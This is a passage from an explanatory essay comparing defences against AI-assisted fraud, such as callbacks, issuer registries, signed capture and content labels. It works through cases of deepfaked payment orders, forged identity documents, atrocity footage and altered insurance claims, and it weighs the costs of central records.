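The harder problem is getting the employee to call and check. Three people face American charges over a scheme that allegedly used fake executives and lawyers to take about $129 million from companies (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). In *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, Heaton (2026) describes the alleged method, in which a fake boss swears an employee to secrecy about a deal and a fake lawyer then calls with the bank details. Heaton argues that the fake lawyer's call was meant to discourage checking. None of the three has been convicted, and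 lawyers for one of them deny the charges.

A firm's payment software could refuse to send money to a new account until a second person records a callback, so the employee could not skip the check. If Arup had never paid the five accounts before, this rule would have held the first payment to each one, giving the firm five chances to stop the fraud.

Content labels add little to a call like this. Ordinary video meetings don't carry credentials, so their absence is not a warning sign. It is more useful for the meeting software to show that a participant has logged in with a company account, though this doesn't help if the account has been stolen.

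Calling back also protects against fraud that involves no AI. The FBI recorded $3 billion in losses to business email compromise in 2025. AI-assisted fraud accounted for a little over $30 million of that, or about 1%, according to *FBI* (2026), a summary of the agency's figures by the security company KnowBe4. The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell whether a fraudster used AI to write an email or produce a voice, but most of these losses would have occurred without deepfakes.

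### A forged identity document

Many banks and lenders let people open accounts by photographing an identity document and filming their face. In August 2023 Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans. The government put the sum involved at HK$200,000.

NIST's identity-proofing guidance, revised in 2025, divides the task into three steps. The service works out which person the applicant claims to be, checks that the evidence is genuine and its details accurate, and then checks that the applicant is that person. For the second step, a bank can inspect the document, ask the issuer about it, or both.

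Inspection software checks the photographed document for wrong fonts, missing security features and signs of editing. NIST asks that automated systems accept no more than 10% of forgeries and reject no more than 10% of genuine documents. If 10,000 people apply to a bank and 100 of them use forgeries, a system that only just meets both limits would accept 10 forgeries and reject 990 genuine documents. About 92% of its rejections would be mistakes. Good products should do better than the limits, but forgeries are improving.

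Checking a document's details with its issuer avoids having to judge whether the image looks genuine. Australia's Document Verification Service, for example, sends the details on a passport or driving licence to the agency that issued it and reports whether they match the agency's records. An AI-generated licence with an invented number fails, however realistic it looks. A mismatch doesn't prove forgery, though, because the applicant may have mistyped a digit or changed their name.

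A forger who copies the details of a real licence will pass the same query, and such details are easy to get. In 2022 a data breach at Optus, an Australian phone company, exposed the identity document numbers of about two million people. The bank therefore still has to compare the applicant's face with a photograph, preferably the one in the issuer's files, because the forger may have chosen the picture on the submitted document.

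NIST's limits for face matching are one false match in 10,000 and one false rejection in 100, much stricter than its limits for documents. The false match rate measures how often a stranger's face happens to pass, but it doesn't cover a deepfake of the right face. NIST therefore separately calls for defences against fake video that an attacker feeds into the system in place of the camera's picture.

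Many phones can read the signed chip in a passport, which gives the bank a stronger check than a picture of the page. The check does not stop someone who uses a stolen passport with a convincing deepfake of its owner, or someone who obtained a genuine passport by deceiving the passport office.

### Footage of an attack

Suppose a woman films an air strike on a market from her window and posts the video anonymously. Nobody could have registered the strike in advance, and the only official account may come from the government whose aircraft dropped the bomb.

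One part of the claim, that the video is new, can be checked against earlier material. If a fingerprint search finds the same pictures posted online two years earlier, the caption is false. Finding no earlier copy proves little, since a newly generated fake has none either.

If the woman's phone signs its recordings, a credential can show which kind of device made the video and roughly when. Young and colleagues argue that a conventional camera without a connection can't give high-confidence results, and that device makers need to build secure hardware into such cameras. Power and phone networks often fail in an attack, so the independent timestamp may come late.

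Even a prompt timestamp is weaker evidence that a video is real than it used to be. If a log records the video's hash 20 minutes after the strike, anyone who didn't know about the strike beforehand had only 20 minutes to make a fake. That would once have ruled out almost every forger, but an AI service can now produce a short clip in minutes. The side that planned the attack could also have prepared a video earlier.

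Investigators do better by comparing the footage with other traces of the event, such as videos from other windows, satellite images, shadows and craters. In 2017 judges at the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based partly on videos of killings that had circulated on social media without signed credentials. A warrant needs less proof than a conviction, and al-Werfalli died before any trial, so no court fully tested the videos.

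The International Bar Association's app, eyeWitness to Atrocities, records the time and place of each photograph, computes a hash and lets the user send the file to secure storage anonymously. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia leaders after a trial in which prosecutors used photographs from the app. In effect the app creates a registry entry when a photograph is taken, but it helps only people who installed it before the attack.

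The woman at the window probably hadn't, but she can send her original file privately to a newsroom, whose staff can examine it, compare it with other evidence and publish it under the newsroom's signature. Viewers then rely on the newsroom's judgement and never learn her name. Staged scenes and well-made fakes can still deceive the newsroom, particularly in the first hours, when there is little to compare them with.

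### Damage in an insurance claim

The insurer Allianz said in 2024 that its British business had seen a 300% rise over a year in cases where people used apps to alter images, videos or documents. It didn't give the starting number, so the total may still be small. In the simplest version, the claimant adds a cracked bumper to a real photograph of a van and attaches a fake repair bill.

Outside records can test parts of this story. A vehicle register shows who keeps the van, shared industry databases list earlier claims, and the insurer can call the garage on a number it looks up independently. An image fingerprint search may reveal that the same picture appeared in an earlier claim. None of these checks shows whether the bumper was intact last Tuesday.

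A label is more useful here than for the air strike, because the insurer can require claimants to take photographs inside its own app. The app signs each picture with the time and place and sends it directly to the insurer, so no social network can strip the data. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that organisations' private logging systems are often useful only internally, but that isn't a drawback for an insurer, which both collects the photograph and decides whether to believe it.

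Suppose that 1% of 10,000 claims contain altered photographs and that the app signs the photographs in 95% of the honest claims. The 100 claims with altered photographs arrive unsigned, along with 495 honest ones from people with old phones or no signal. About one in six unsigned claims would then contain altered photographs. That justifies sending an inspector but not refusing the claim, especially since someone whose house has burned down may have lost their phone too.

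A signed photograph can still mislead. The damage may be older than the policy, the claimant may have caused it, or the claimant may have photographed an edited picture on a good screen. An inspector can catch some of these deceptions, but a visit costs more than a small claim is worth, so insurers will pay some false claims whichever system they use.

### What decides the choice?

| Deception | Record to check | What a label adds | If the check finds nothing | Who must act | What still gets through |
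|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented court case | Published judgments and laws | At most, that AI helped with the brief | The case is probably invented | The lawyer, or the court at filing | Real cases misdescribed or since overturned |
| Deepfaked payment order | A phone number already in the directory | Very little | Hold the payment | The employee, or the payment software | Altered directories, hijacked numbers, insiders |
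| Forged identity document | The issuer's files | A passport chip protects the details and photograph | Invented details, or an honest error | The bank and the issuer | Stolen details with a deepfaked face |
| Footage of an attack | Only earlier copies of recycled footage | Device, time and sometimes place | Little can be concluded | The witness and the newsroom | Staged scenes and new fakes |
| Altered claim photograph | Policies, past claims, the garage | Time, place and an unedited file | Send an inspector | The insurer | Old or deliberate damage |

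A registry is the better defence when somebody other than the claimant recorded the relevant fact before the claim. The claimant's skill with AI then hardly matters, because the checker doesn't have to judge the quality of the fake. The advantage disappears if the forger can write to the record, as in fraudulent property sales, or if the fraud moves somewhere the record doesn't cover, as when scammers switched to messaging apps outside the sender-name registry.

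A known publisher can use both defences. The bank in the fake insolvency video can sign its genuine videos and list every official statement on its website. Viewers can use the signature to verify a genuine copy. If they have the fake, they can check the list and see that it contains no such announcement, which helps only if the bank keeps the list complete. A small publisher that can't afford a signing system can still keep a list.

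Labels made at capture suit new events, and it also helps to wait, since independent evidence accumulates over hours and days. A missing label should be treated as weak evidence of deception unless most honest people in the same position would have had one, which is true for the insurer's app but not for the market.

Signatures work badly for anonymous sources, because a signature is meant to link a statement to somebody. But people can sometimes check a claim without checking its source. If a leaked memo mentions a flight, a payment or a company's registration number, a reporter can test those details against outside records without anyone learning who leaked it. A match doesn't authenticate the memo, since a forger can look up the same details, but a flight that could not have happened would discredit it.

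### The price of central records

A check that stops impostors will also stop some rightful people. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar describe a large randomised trial in the Indian state of Jharkhand, where officials began to require fingerprint checks before handing out subsidised food. The requirement alone didn't reduce theft from the programme, but it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an ID. Later reforms that used data from the checks coincided with much less theft, but also with lower benefits for genuine recipients.

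The lockout can be deliberate. After the Optus breach, Australia set up a register of compromised identity documents, and its verification service now rejects any document on that list. This stops a thief from using a stolen licence number, but it also stops the owner from using the licence online until a replacement arrives. That is a reasonable trade for people with several documents, but someone with only one may be unable to open an account.

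When a central record goes offline, everyone who relies on it loses access at once. In December 2024 a cyberattack that Ukrainian officials blamed on Russia took down the justice ministry's registers, including those for property, companies and marriages, and it took weeks to restore them all. Signed documents are less vulnerable to such failures, because a checker who already holds the issuer's public key can test a passport chip without contacting anyone. Offline checks also prevent the issuer from learning where people use their documents, but the checker may not find out that the issuer has cancelled a document.

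Whoever keeps a record also decides who is in it. Amnesty International reported in 2017 that officials in Myanmar were deleting Rohingya people, a persecuted Muslim minority, from the household lists that show who lives where. Checking those lists would wrongly suggest that a deleted family had never lived at its address. In such cases, old photographs, letters and copies of earlier lists held abroad may be better evidence than the official record.

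Private companies hold similar power over some records and labels, such as browser makers over website certificates and Apple over Reference Images. A website owner or photographer has little recourse against a wrong decision, and a government can more easily pressure one company than fifty.

When independent parties hold copies of a registry, as in Certificate Transparency, it is harder to alter a record secretly. The copies don't help someone whom the keeper refused to enter. That person needs a way to appeal to someone who can correct the record, and forgers will try to use it too. If a bank restores locked-out customers' access after only a video call, fraudsters will use deepfakes to get into other people's accounts. Appeals therefore need an independent check, such as a visit to a branch or a letter to an address already on file, even though this makes them slower for people who were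 wrongly locked out.
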